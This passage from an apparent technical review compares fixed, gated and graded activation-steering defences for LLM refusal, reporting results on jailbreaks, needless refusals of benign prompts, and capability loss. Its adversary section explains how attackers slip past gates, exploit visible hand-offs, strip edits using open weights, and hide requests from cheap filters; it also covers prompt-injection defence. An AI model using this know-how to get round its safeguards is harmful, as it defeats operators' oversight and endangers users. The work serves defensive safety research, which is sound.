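The gate removed nearly all of the general loss but much less of the local loss. With CAST, Llama lost 0.07 points on MMLU, a change small enough to be taken for noise, while the share of benign neighbours it answered fell by 26.3 points. The gate stays closed for MMLU's exam questions because they look nothing like a request for a nerve agent, so MMLU doesn't measure what happens when the gate opens by mistake.

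CAST might do better if its steering strength were set separately and higher, but that would not help with harmful prompts that fail to open the gate or with similar harmless prompts that open it.

The triggers for needless refusals also vary by method and model. On Llama, CAST mostly refused harmless prompts that shared the structure of a harmful one, while on Gemma it mostly refused those that shared its words. AlphaSteer on Llama often reacted to structure but rarely to alarming words. An operator who tests only questions containing words like "bomb" would miss most of these refusals.

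### When the general loss is the larger one

AlphaSteer on Gemma shows the opposite pattern to CAST on Llama. It preserved 94.8% of the benign neighbours but lost 10.2 points on MMLU, almost a third of the model's margin over random guessing. AdaSteer on Mistral similarly preserved 96.0% of the neighbours and lost 11.85 points.

AlphaSteer should have prevented this by leaving harmless activations almost unchanged, but that constraint covers only activations similar to those in its harmless sample. Here the sample came from Alpaca's everyday instructions and from CoCoNot, a dataset about when models should decline a request. A long prompt containing five solved exam questions may well produce activations outside the space those examples cover. The constraint did hold in the tests that Sheng and colleagues ran, but an operator still has to check each new task.

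AlphaSteer's MMLU losses are unlikely to come mainly from the edit reacting to the multiple-choice format, which some of the harmful prompts share with MMLU. Llama had the smallest loss, even though AlphaSteer made it refuse the most neighbours with a familiar structure. If the format were the main cause, Llama should have had the largest loss.

The neighbour score counts any answer that isn't a refusal as preserved, however poor the answer is, so it can miss a drop in quality. A model that has lost 10 points on MMLU may be giving worse answers to the neighbour prompts too.

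### A larger model reverses the order

Canesse and colleagues repeated the neighbour test on Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters but uses only some of them for each token.

| Method | Harmful prompts refused | Benign neighbours not refused |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 18.0% | 98.6% |
| Fixed vector | 62.5% | 94.5% |
| CAST | 44.6% | 94.6% |
| AdaSteer | 73.6% | 84.2% |
| AlphaSteer | 79.7% | 74.8% |

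On this model, the gate reduced protection by 18 points and preserved almost no additional capability. The fixed vector preserved far more neighbours than AlphaSteer, which had the best average preservation on the smaller models. Sheng and colleagues argue that an always-on refusal vector is infeasible in deployment because it causes needless refusals, but this result is an exception.

It may partly reflect the point on its own trade-off at which each method was tested. A stronger fixed vector would presumably have stopped more harmful prompts but also refused more neighbours. Each row reports a single setting, so the table can't show which method would do best if all stopped the same share of harmful prompts. Canesse and colleagues conclude only that the trade-off persists in a larger model.

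### Changing only the condition

Other studies also hold the edit constant and vary only when or how strongly it acts. The cleanest is *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026), which mainly used Falcon-Mamba 7B, a model with recurrent updates instead of attention. Bosco and Srinivasan added the same refusal direction either to every prompt or only when a probe flagged the prompt as harmful. Attack success was identical in the two cases, at 5.0%, 30.0% and 16.5% for three kinds of jailbreak. However, the model refused 86.0% of harmless prompts that sound harmful when the direction was always added, compared with 12.0% when it was gated by the probe, the same rate as the unsteered model.

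That is about as good as a gate can do, but the test was easy because the probe had trained on similar prompts. On the harder prompts of OR-Bench, which the probe had not seen, the gated model refused 46.3%. The gate opened for only 21% of these prompts, so the model must have refused at least 25% of them without the gate's help. The gate never opened on MMLU, and accuracy stayed at 47.8%. Here too, the intervention left the general benchmark score unchanged but was triggered by harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

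Park, Seo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Misses Visual Risk*, made a similar comparison for graded strength, using models that accept images as well as text. Their edit moves an activation $h$ part of the way toward $\mu$, the average activation at the start of the model's responses to 50 plainly unsafe requests:

$$h' = h + r\,(\mu - h).$$

At $r = 0$ the activation stays the same, and at $r = 1$ it becomes $\mu$. To set $r$, the method has the model describe the image in one sentence, then adds that description and a safety instruction to the user's query. The model generates three tokens from this prompt, and the more they resemble the opening of a refusal, the higher $r$ is. The model then answers the original query, with the edit applied to the first three tokens of its answer.

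Park and colleagues compared this adaptive strength with three constant strengths on LLaVA 1.5 7B. The attack figures below are averages over their five sets of attacks. MM-Vet has open-ended questions about images, and ScienceQA has multiple-choice science questions.

| Strength $r$ | Average attack success | MM-Vet | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (unsteered) | 48.3% | 30.5 | 69.5 |
| 0.25 for every request | 39.3% | 30.1 | 68.6 |
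| 0.5 for every request | 9.7% | 23.9 | 65.5 |
| 0.75 for every request | 2.8% | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Adaptive | 6.7% | 30.5 | 69.5 |

No constant strength worked well. At 0.25 the edit barely harmed the model's capability but also did little to stop attacks. At 0.75 it stopped more attacks than the adaptive version but made the model useless. Between 0.5 and 0.75, the ScienceQA score fell far more steeply than the quadratic loss that Wolf and colleagues derived for small strengths. A score of 3 is well below chance, so the model must mostly have stopped choosing an option.

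Adaptive strength reduced capability or increased needless refusals on some models. MM-Vet scores fell by 2.0 points on LLaVA-OneVision 7B and by 1.8 on Qwen-VL-Chat. On LLaVA 1.5 7B, needless refusals rose from 4.0% to 7.2% on XSTest and from 23.4% to 27.7% on OR-Bench. AutoSteer, an earlier method that applies its edit when a risk score passes a threshold, increased refusals far more. It lowered the same model's MM-Vet score by only 1.2 points but raised refusals on XSTest from 4.0% to 62.4%. CAST showed the same pattern on Llama.

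### Behaviours other than refusal

DSAS, which scales an edit at each token, provides some evidence from work on reducing toxic language. Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues added it to three existing edits on three models: a constant vector, a shift set by a classifier's boundary, and a trained map that rescales and shifts each dimension. With the same limits on general loss as before, the scaled edits produced 18% to 65% less toxicity than the unscaled ones across all nine pairings. They also varied the edit strength and plotted the whole trade-off between toxicity and MMLU score, which PatchBench does not do, and report that scaling gave better MMLU scores at any given level of toxicity.

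A test of DSAS illustrates a kind of damage that refusal rates don't measure. Researchers steered a model away from the subject of bananas, chosen to avoid printing offensive text, then gave it the opening of a fairy tale about an old man in a forest. With a constant steering vector, the model wrote a passage about computer programming. With DSAS, it continued the story, even at twice the steering strength.

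Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, looked for side effects on a wider range of behaviours. They steered three small models to hallucinate less, to show less bias, or to stop refusing (as an attacker would), and measured what else changed. If $y_d$ and $y_d'$ are the scores on test $d$ before and after steering, their measure over the $n$ tests of other behaviours is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{d}\,(y_d' - y_d)^2}.$$

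Squaring the changes makes an unintended improvement count as much as an unintended decline, so the metric measures unpredictability as well as damage. Under the standard settings, reasoning scores changed by less than 2%. Social behaviours, such as flattering the user, and moral and political judgements changed by over 10% on Llama 3.1 8B, and a reasoning test would have missed most of these changes.

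Adding CAST's gate reduced the side effects of removing refusals without making the steering less effective. The gate helped less with bias, because the bias prompts resembled the everyday instructions used for calibration, so it opened too often. Even with a gate, steering against one type of hallucination made Llama more biased and more willing to answer harmful requests.

### How far the results carry

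PatchBench tests only refusal, and its main results come from models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The methods ranked differently on the one larger model. The figures for CAST also depend on which model writes the benign neighbours. When Canesse and colleagues used GPT-4o instead of Mistral Large, the share of neighbours that Llama answered under CAST fell from 70.8% to 60.6%, though the average ranking of the methods stayed the same. The test favours the edits in one respect, because their harmful training prompts came from the same benchmark and the prompts used to tune them included benign neighbours. An operator facing unfamiliar attacks might therefore see larger losses.

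A third of the prompts in PatchBench-Local are benign neighbours, a far larger share than in ordinary traffic. This affects which edit is cheapest. On Gemma, AlphaSteer lost 10.2 points on MMLU and 4.0 on neighbours, while CAST lost 0.5 and 22.0. Suppose benign neighbours make up a share $q$ of harmless requests, MMLU stands in for the rest, and a point lost on either is equally bad. CAST then costs less whenever

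$$0.5\,(1-q) + 22.0\,q < 10.2\,(1-q) + 4.0\,q,$$

which holds for $q$ below about 35%. A general chat service is surely far below that, and CAST is the cheaper edit there, although it also stops fewer harmful prompts (58.5% against 65.8%). A toxicologist or a security engineer may send mostly benign neighbours, and for them AlphaSteer would cost less.

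## How adversaries evade each kind of intervention

An intervention that stops most attacks may still fail against an attacker who keeps rewriting a request until some version works. Which versions work depends on how the intervention responds to the request.

### One way through or two

With a fixed edit, the attacker needs a prompt that the edited model answers. A gate adds a second way through, because a missed trigger leaves the original model exposed. Let $A_0$ be the set of prompts that get a harmful answer from the original model, $A_v$ the set that gets one from the model with vector $v$ added, and $G$ the set that opens the gate. The prompts that succeed are

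$$\text{fixed: } A_v, \qquad \text{gated: } (A_0 \setminus G) \cup (A_v \cap G).$$

Suppose the edit can only turn harmful answers into refusals, so that $A_v$ lies inside $A_0$. Any prompt that evades the fixed edit then also evades a gated edit of equal strength, whether or not the gate opens, so gating can only give the attacker more options. With a graded edit, the attacker looks for a prompt whose dose is too small to change the answer.

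The usual reply is that the strengths need not be equal, since a gate that spares harmless requests allows a much stronger edit. If the gate misses a share $m$ of attack prompts, the original model answers a share $s_0$ of those, and the strongly edited model answers a share $s_w$ of the rest, the attack success rate is

$$m s_0 + (1-m)\,s_w.$$

With $m$ at 10%, $s_0$ at 50% and $s_w$ at zero, 5% of attacks succeed. Many more may succeed against a fixed edit mild enough for everyday use. In tests by Stickland and colleagues, for example, a fixed edit of moderate strength barely reduced jailbreaks of the original model.

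This reply works well against attackers who don't adapt. But $m$ is an average over a particular set of prompts, and an attacker who discovers a kind of prompt that the gate misses can keep using it. For that attacker $m$ is close to 1, so the strength of the edit makes little difference. Attackers can also keep trying. If each attempt independently has a 5% chance of working, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

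### Full, zero and partial doses

The table compares the designs on the toy model's disguised nerve-agent demand, at (2, 0.8). The model refuses when the second number exceeds 1.5, and the refusal vector is $(-1, 2)$. The last column shows how far the attacker would have to lower the second number by further disguise, keeping the first at 2.

| Intervention | Dose | Second number after the edit | Outcome | Attack works once the original second number is below about |
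|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.8 | Answers | 1.5 |
| Fixed, $\alpha = 0.5$ | 0.5 | 1.8 | Refuses | 0.5 |
| Fixed, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 2.8 | Refuses | −0.5 |
| Gate at $\theta = 0.4$, $\alpha = 1$ | 0 | 0.8 | Answers | 0.87 |
| Gate at $\theta = 0.3$, $\alpha = 1$ | 1 | 2.8 | Refuses | 0.63 |
| Graded, $\alpha = 1$ | 0.4 | 1.6 | Refuses | 0.75 |

The full fixed dose is the hardest to evade, but it also makes the model refuse the soup recipe. The weaker fixed edit, the gate at 0.3 and the graded edit all let the model answer the recipe. Of these three, the weaker fixed edit forces an adversary to disguise a request the most. The operator could make the gate harder to evade than the weaker fixed edit by lowering its threshold to 0.2, which changes the gate's figure in the last column to 0.41 and still doesn't alter the recipe's activation.

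In every row, the last column is also the threshold above which the model refuses a harmless request with the same first number. In this toy model, making harmful requests harder to disguise therefore means refusing more of the harmless requests that resemble them.

### Seven jailbreaks against three designs

Sheng and colleagues compared AlphaSteer with CAST and with their own fixed refusal vector, which they applied to every prompt. They used seven jailbreak methods on 100 harmful questions. Each cell gives the percentage of jailbreaks refused by the original model, then by the model with the fixed vector, with CAST and with AlphaSteer.

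| Jailbreak | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIM | 92, 100, 92, 100 | 25, 100, 25, 100 | 0, 100, 91, 100 |
| AutoDAN | 48, 100, 51, 99 | 2, 100, 27, 100 | 5, 100, 74, 98 |
| Cipher | 0, 100, 67, 63 | 1, 100, 33, 100 | 0, 100, 80, 100 |
| GCG | 58, 100, 99, 97 | 22, 100, 96, 100 | 75, 100, 83, 100 |
| Jailbroken | 75, 100, 81, 92 | 71, 100, 91, 95 | 68, 96, 66, 99 |
| PAIR | 45, 100, 96, 98 | 19, 100, 99, 88 | 17, 100, 37, 91 |
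| ReNeLLM | 28, 100, 96, 100 | 4, 100, 100, 98 | 8, 100, 80, 99 |
| Lowest of the seven | 0, 100, 51, 63 | 1, 100, 25, 88 | 0, 96, 37, 91 |

An attacker can choose the method that works best, so the last row matters more than an average. By that measure, fixed interventions do best on all three models, followed by graded and then gated ones. On Qwen, CAST refused nearly every PAIR and ReNeLLM prompt but did no better than the unprotected model against AIM. Most likely, AIM prompts did not open the gate, although the refusal rates alone can't rule out that the edit was too weak.

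As in other tests, CAST's gate also made the opposite mistake on mathematics, and all three models scored zero on two sets of problems.

The fixed vector achieved its near-perfect record at a strength too high for practical use. At that strength, it cut accuracy on GSM8K from 81% to 65% on Llama, from 96% to 1% on Qwen and from 79% to 0% on Gemma. The share of XSTest's harmless prompts that Llama answered fell from 92.4% to 4%. In one example, the model responded to an encoded jailbreak with gibberish, so some of the protection comes from the model losing its ability to give coherent answers.

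A milder fixed edit can lose the advantage altogether. Sheng and colleagues also tested Surgical, which removes the part of a refusal vector linked to needless refusals and applies the rest to every prompt. On Gemma, Surgical preserved far more of the model's ability than the full vector did, but the model refused only 2% of AIM, 1% of AutoDAN and 5% of Cipher prompts.

### What a fixed list of attacks leaves out

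Sheng and colleagues kept all seven jailbreak methods and the test questions out of AlphaSteer's training data. Their results show that it can transfer to unfamiliar attacks, but not how it performs when attackers adapt to it.

A steering strength tuned on one existing attack can be too weak against another. With AlphaSteer at strength 0.1, Llama refused 99% of prompts from the AdvPrompter attack, up from 61% without steering, so an operator who tuned the strength on that attack might have stopped there. But against one version of FlipAttack, Llama refused no prompts at any tested strength up to 0.4, then 18% at 0.45 and 84% at the default of 0.5.

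Sheng and colleagues also ran GCG with full access to each defended model. Unprotected Llama refused 57.5% of these attacks, the model with the fixed vector 79.5%, and the model with AlphaSteer 95.5%. This reverses the order in the table, where the fixed vector had stopped every stored GCG prompt. They suggest that an edit which changes with the input is harder to optimise against than a constant one. This may be right, and the result counts against the idea that input-conditioned edits are always easier to evade. But the attack was fairly weak, since it did no better against unprotected Llama than the stored prompts had. GCG is also a general method that was not designed to lower the output of the linear probe that sets AlphaSteer's steering strength.

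The ranking of trained defences can also reverse when attackers adapt to them. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) compares two ways of training models to ignore instructions planted in other text, BCT and activation consistency training. On GPT-OSS-20B, BCT did better against fixed attacks but worse against an attacker trained on each defended model. That attacker succeeded 57.4% of the time against BCT and 37.0% against activation consistency training. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues bypassed 12 published defences, with success rates above 90% for most, although the majority of the original papers had reported rates near zero.

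Methods with a mathematical guarantee still need such tests. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) borrows a tool from control theory that keeps a moving system inside a safe region. It trains a function $b(h)$ to be positive for safe activations and negative for unsafe ones. At each token, if $b(h)$ is negative, the method moves the activation toward the safe region, changing its course as little as possible. Tran and colleagues point out that the guarantee holds only if $b$ correctly identifies what is safe. If a disguised request gets a positive value, the method makes no correction.

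### Edits that are always on and make jailbreaks easier

*Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (Goyal and Daumé, 2026) provides strong evidence that an edit is not safer simply because it is always on, despite what the two-targets argument could suggest. The paper studies edits meant to reduce over-refusal and tests whether they preserve general ability, refusals of plainly harmful requests, and refusals of the same requests inside jailbreaks.

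Goyal and Daumé tested five methods, applying each to every request. Four add a constant vector, which comes from a difference in means, the weights of a linear probe, direct training on good answers (SSV), or a combination of probing and training (ReFT-r1). The fifth, PartialOR, finds a direction for needless refusals, subtracts its overlap with the direction for justified refusals, and removes the remaining direction from the activations. They used 256 training examples and included harmful requests paired with refusals so that the methods would learn to preserve those refusals. They chose the intervention strength that best separated answers to harmless requests from answers to harmful ones.

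The jailbreak test combined 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests. A safety classifier scored the responses, with 1 meaning fully safe. Each cell gives the score without steering, followed by the range of changes across the five methods.

| Model | Harmless but alarming prompts answered | Safety on plain harmful requests | Safety under jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.84, +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.97, −0.10 to +0.01 | 0.55, −0.30 to −0.19 |
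| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.84, +0.04 to +0.10 | 0.88, −0.03 to +0.05 | 0.60, −0.18 to −0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.68, +0.16 to +0.32 | 0.95, −0.08 to +0.01 | 0.92, −0.15 to −0.08 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.63, +0.09 to +0.18 | 0.92, +0.04 | 0.60, −0.16 to −0.10 |

Safety on plain requests mostly stayed about the same, but every method lowered safety under jailbreaks on every model. On the larger Llama, the probe-based vector lowered this score the most, from 0.55 to 0.25. PartialOR, which is explicitly designed to protect justified refusals, still lowered it to 0.30. General ability also stayed mostly intact, except that SSV lowered Qwen's MMLU score by 0.29. An operator who tested only general ability and safety on plain requests would therefore have approved most of these edits.

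Goyal and Daumé examined Qwen's activations for an explanation and found that harmful requests with jailbreak text have activations close to those of harmless requests. An edit that makes the model more willing to answer harmless requests therefore also affects disguised harmful ones. In the toy model, suppose the operator subtracts 0.2 times the refusal vector. The blunt demand moves from (1, 2) to (1.2, 1.6), and the model still refuses it. A lightly disguised demand moves from (2, 1.7) to (2.2, 1.3), and the model answers it, because disguised requests start closer to the refusal boundary than plain ones.

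These results show that an edit doesn't protect a model just by running on every request. Because the edits push toward compliance, the results are not evidence that a fixed refusal vector weakens a model under attack. The largest model tested had 8 billion parameters. Goyal and Daumé add that tuning an edit on known jailbreaks might help, but the benefit might not carry over to new ones.

*Steering Externalities* reports the same problem with a vector built from 100 harmless instructions, each paired with a refusal and a compliant reply. The vector cut Gemma 7B's refusals of everyday prompts from 18% to 1%. Across the models tested, automated attackers that saw only the model's replies then succeeded far more often, in some cases nearly 99% of the time. The paper attributes much of the effect to the first few tokens of the answer. The vector makes the model less likely to open with a refusal,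 and the model tends to continue as it began.

### An always-on edit tested by attackers who know it

The strongest argument for always-on edits comes from defence against indirect prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or email take over a model that reads it. *CounterSteer* (Russinovich, 2026) subtracts a constant direction, associated with following such instructions, from every token of retrieved text at a few layers. The operator only needs to know which tokens came from outside, so there is "no detection decision to evade".

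Russinovich tested the method against attackers with different resources. None of 2,052 attacks replayed from an earlier contest succeeded. An automated search that could see the defended model's output succeeded in 3 of 18 examples where the goal was to trigger an unauthorised action. A stronger adaptive attacker succeeded 67% and 73% of the time against two undefended models, and 17.5% and 18.8% with the defence on.

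Attackers who had the exact vector and could compute gradients through the defended model succeeded in at most 2 of 52 cases. The defence therefore doesn't seem to depend on keeping the vector secret, though a better search method might make more use of the vector. Russinovich also found that the defence is sensitive to its fixed strength, because some blandly worded injections worked at the strength chosen. The defence was weaker when the attacker tried only to alter a detail of a legitimate action, resisting 13 of 18 such attempts.

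Models kept 93% to 100% of their performance on ordinary tasks, with larger losses on some tasks that required reasoning about the edited text. The losses stay small because an agent's operator can apply the edit to retrieved text and leave the user's instructions unchanged. This separation isn't available in chat misuse, where the user is the attacker and harmful and harmless requests both appear in the user's messages.

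### Can a cheap filter ever be enough?

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch et al., 2025) proves that a filter that runs significantly faster than the model it guards cannot always tell adversarial prompts from innocent ones. For any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a source of adversarial prompts such that the adversarial prompts make the model produce harmful output and no filter that fast can tell the two sources apart.

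The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are quick to create but slow to solve. The standard example asks for

$$r^{2^t} \bmod n, \qquad n = pq,$$

where $p$ and $q$ are large primes. Someone who doesn't know the primes has to square $r$ repeatedly, $t$ times in a row. Someone who does know them can first reduce the exponent $2^t$ modulo $(p-1)(q-1)$. With $p = 7$, $q = 11$, $t = 10$ and $r = 2$, the exponent 1,024 shrinks to 4, and the answer is $2^4 = 16$. Real puzzles use numbers large enough for this shortcut to save an enormous amount of work.

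In the proof, the attacker encrypts a harmful request with a puzzle's solution and hides the result in the random choices used to write an innocent-looking prompt. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle and recover the request, but the filter does not, so it cannot distinguish the prompt from an ordinary one.

Several assumptions limit what follows from this:

- Time-lock puzzles must exist, which most cryptographers consider plausible.
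- The filter must be much faster than the model, and it cannot use the model's weights or internal workings.
- The model must be one that decodes and obeys such prompts. Ball and colleagues construct it for the purpose and acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

The theorem therefore proves that some models can't be protected this way, but not that any deployed model is one of them. Ball and colleagues reply that attacks in cryptography have often looked artificial before someone used them. They also prove a related result for filters that check answers, even filters slower than the model, but it concerns cases where judging whether an answer is harmful is computationally hard, which isn't true of a plain recipe for a nerve agent.

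The theorem applies most directly to small separate classifiers that read only the text, such as the Llama Guard gate that Stickland and colleagues tried. It doesn't cover a gate that reads the model's activations, because a probe takes little compute itself but uses the results of the model's much larger computation. To act on the hidden request after solving the puzzle, the model has to represent it somewhere in its activations. A gate that checks an early layer, or only the prompt, may still run before the model has recovered the request. Even a later gate isn't guaranteed to work, because its probe has to recognise the request.

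### What the attacker can see and change

An outside user of a chat service can only send text and read the replies. With only that access, human testers got harmful answers to more than half of their requests from a model with circuit breakers. An attacker can revise a prompt based on whether the last version worked, without knowing whether the service uses a fixed, gated or graded edit.

Some users can also see when a gate fires, for example because the service shows a notice that another model has taken over. This feedback can greatly reduce the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose one wording in 100 gets past the gate, and the model answers one in 100 of those that do. Without feedback, an attacker who tries combinations at random needs about 10,000 attempts on average. An attacker who can tell which safeguard stopped a request may need only about 200, if they can work on one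 safeguard at a time and getting past the second doesn't undo the solution to the first.

An attacker learns less from a steering gate such as CAST's than from a hand-off, because the gate's reply looks like an ordinary refusal. A fixed edit has no trigger to detect. Operators who want to keep visible notices can instead limit repeated attempts, for instance with account-based checks like OpenAI's. Even with feedback, attackers can't easily beat a good classifier, and paid testers found only one high-risk vulnerability in Anthropic's latest cascade.

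People who hold a model's weights can remove any runtime edit, whether fixed or input-conditioned, by running the model without it. Removal takes more work if the edit is built into the released weights, but Arditi and colleagues needed only a few hundred prompts to find and erase a refusal direction. The embedding attacks that defeated circuit breakers also required access to the weights.

Open weights can also help someone attack a hosted service that runs the same model with a private edit. One of the attackers in Russinovich's tests rebuilt the defence from the public weights and the published procedure, then developed prompts against that copy. Even if the operator keeps the vector, the gate's threshold and the agent's accounts private, an attacker can test prompts on a close substitute without sending the service any requests.

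## How predictable each kind of intervention is

Predictability can mean that testers can foresee how the model will behave, that the operator can explain a particular answer afterwards, or that users know when an intervention has affected them. An intervention can do well on one of these and badly on another, so a fixed edit may not be more predictable in every sense than one that depends on the request, even though the operator knows in advance exactly what the fixed edit will add to every activation.

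### What testers have to cover

A fixed edit gives testers one altered model. Every prompt in an ordinary benchmark passes through the edit, so the results show its effects. The edit also keeps similar requests similar at the layer where it acts. If two wordings of a request have activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, then

$$(h_1 + \alpha v) - (h_2 + \alpha v) = h_1 - h_2.$$

With a gated intervention, testers have to check the edited model, the unedited model and the boundary between them. If two wordings of a prompt produce activations $h_1$ and $h_2$, and only the first wording opens the gate, the difference between the activations becomes $h_1 - h_2 + \alpha v$, which is large even if the wordings are nearly the same.

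In the toy model, a gate with a threshold of 0.4 and a strength of 1 can treat two wordings of the treaty question differently even when their activations are close. The wording at (2, 0.87) scores 0.399, so the gate stays closed and the model answers. The wording at (2, 0.88) scores 0.403, so the gate opens, the edit raises the second number to 2.88, and the model refuses. A fixed edit at strength 0.5 raises the second numbers to 1.87 and 1.88, and the model refuses both. The fixed edit also has a boundary between answering and refusing, at an original second number of 0.5, but the edited activation doesn't jump there. A graded edit whose dose changes smoothly doesn't cause a jump either.

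Real requests can lie close to a gate's boundary. With the gate Kwon and colleagues built for Qwen2.5, about four in five harmful requests scored within 0.2 of the boundary, on a scale from −1 to 1. CAST's scores can be even closer together, which is one reason it is so sensitive to its settings.

Gates also make ordinary tests less informative. If a gate fires on 2% of harmless requests, a test with 1,000 harmless prompts applies the edit only about 20 times, so testers have to look for prompts near the gate's boundary. An operator who combines five conditions, each with its own edit, has up to 32 combinations to check.

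A gate that takes earlier activity into account is even harder to test, because it can treat identical requests differently. OpenAI's account-based checks work this way, as does fallback that persists through a conversation. The Fable 5 system card (Anthropic, 2026) gives results from a benchmark of 89 coding tasks with five attempts at each. In 20.9% of Fable's attempts, a classifier fired and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the task, so how much of the work each model did depended on when the classifier fired.

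Fable scored 84.3% on this benchmark, Opus 4.8 scored 82.7%, and Mythos 5, without the safeguards, scored 88.0%. If the interrupted attempts had been typical, and switching to Opus partway had worked as well as using it from the start, Fable should have scored about 86.9%. Its lower score could be due to chance, harder than average tasks among those interrupted, or a loss of performance from changing models in the middle of a task. To reproduce one of these results, a tester needs the whole session history as well as the request.

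### One vector, opposite effects

The case for fixed edits assumes that a known change to the activations has a known effect on behaviour. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that for many behaviours it doesn't. They steered Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B on 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about traits such as corrigibility or short-sightedness. For each question, they compared the model's scores for the answer that shows the trait, $y_+$, and the answer that doesn't, $y_-$:

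$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-).$$

A straight line was fitted to measurements of $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5. A negative slope means the vector pushes the model away from the trait it should promote. In several of the datasets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions.

Some of the variation was unrelated to the trait. The vectors often worked better when the answer matching the trait had a particular label, such as B instead of A, although the training examples used both labels equally often. They also tended to work less well when Tan and colleagues added instructions to the prompt. They transferred best between prompts under which the unsteered model already behaved similarly. This is a problem for operators, who usually want a vector to produce behaviour that the model would not show by itself.

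Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 of these behaviours in Llama 2 7B. Steering moved scores the wrong way on about a third of questions overall, and on 3% to 50% of questions for individual behaviours. They tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, and none clearly outperformed the others. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in almost unrelated directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they worked about equally well.

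Because a steering vector is an average, it can push the model toward the unwanted answer on some questions. Suppose that changing from the unwanted answer to the wanted one moves the activation by (1, 4) on one question and by (1, −2) on another. The steering vector is the average of these changes, (1, 1). Its dot product with the first change is 5, so it helps on that question. Its dot product with the second is −1, so it pushes slightly toward the unwanted answer. Braun and colleagues found that steering was more reliable when the individual changes pointed in similar directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer study of the same datasets, concludes that a single direction is too simple for behaviours that the model represents in a nonlinear way.

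Whether a steering vector works also depends on the prompt's own activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures into four types. In the most common type, the prompt's activation pointed against the steering vector. This type made up 30% to 90% of failures, depending on the group of tests. Another 10% to 27% occurred where the model was highly sensitive to small disturbances.

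Stronger steering affects more prompts but can degrade the text. In *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering at standard strengths failed on about a quarter of prompts. A strength of 8 shifted the scores on almost all of them, but the model's text often became incoherent or wandered off topic.

Most of these studies used multiple-choice questions, whereas *When is Your LLM Steerable?* judged 1.42 million written answers. They came from three models with up to 3 billion parameters, steered towards 150 target concepts on 50 everyday prompts. Steering succeeded if the answer was coherent and expressed the concept. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These averages include steering strengths that no operator would choose, but the success rate stayed low at every strength. The best strength varied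 greatly between concepts and somewhat less between prompts. It also varied between models, and one type of vector needed strengths more than 20 times smaller on Llama than on the other two.

These results don't transfer directly to refusal. Many of the behaviours were personality traits or matters of style, and a shift in the wrong direction doesn't necessarily change the answer. For example, an answer whose lead drops from 5 to 4 is still ahead. The fixed refusal vector that Sheng and colleagues tested was predictable against jailbreaks only at a strength too high for practical use. Operators who want a weaker intervention have to choose a strength from the range where responses vary most.

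### Forecasting whether a vector will work

Some reversals are consistent enough that an operator can correct them by flipping the vector's sign. In *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026) studied vectors for single attention heads, the units that make up the attention part of a layer, and found some that detect a concept well but suppress it when added. These inverted vectors appeared in all three models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, and reversed the behaviour on average over many inputs.

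Torop and colleagues can find the right sign without generating any text. They steer one head and check how a later head that also detects the concept responds. If $a(q)$ is the later head's output for input $q$, $a_\alpha(q)$ is its output under steering, and $\mu$ is its own concept vector, the response is

$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(a_\alpha(q) - a(q)) \cdot \mu\big]}{\sqrt{\operatorname{Var}\big(a(q) \cdot \mu\big)}}.$$

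Positive steering with an ordinary vector moves the later heads toward the concept, but with an inverted vector it moves them away, as if the concept were absent. Choosing each vector's sign by checking which way the later heads move improved an established steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%.

An inverted vector could still make a good gate, because a gate only has to detect harmful requests. A high detection score is not evidence that a vector will control behaviour, which an edit has to do.

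Researchers disagree about whether simpler statistics can forecast success. Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, divide the squared distance between the two groups' averages by the spread within the groups:

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the steering vector, and each trace is one group's variance summed over all dimensions. Across six models and 38 datasets, seven of them about safety, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with how strongly steering worked, accounting for about 58% of the variation. But *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship between separation and steering success across 50 behaviours.

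The two studies measured separation differently, which may explain part of the conflict. The earlier one used the size of the difference between the groups without dividing by their spread. In one dimension, two groups with averages 10 apart and standard deviations of 20 overlap heavily and have a ratio of 0.125, while groups only 2 apart with standard deviations of 0.5 barely overlap and have a ratio of 8. The studies also judged success differently. Bhattarai and Alhanai measured shifts in multiple-choice scores, and they acknowledge that a vector that does well on this measure might still spoil written answers.

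Even a good ratio describes a behaviour as a whole, so it doesn't identify the requests on which the vector will backfire. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* comes closer, with a classifier that compares the steered and unsteered activations over the first few tokens of an answer and predicts whether the edit will be too weak, successful or too strong. Its average F1 score is about 0.7 on concepts it wasn't trained on. An operator could use these predictions to adjust or cancel the edit for a particular request, but the edit would then no longer be fixed.

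### Explaining one answer afterwards

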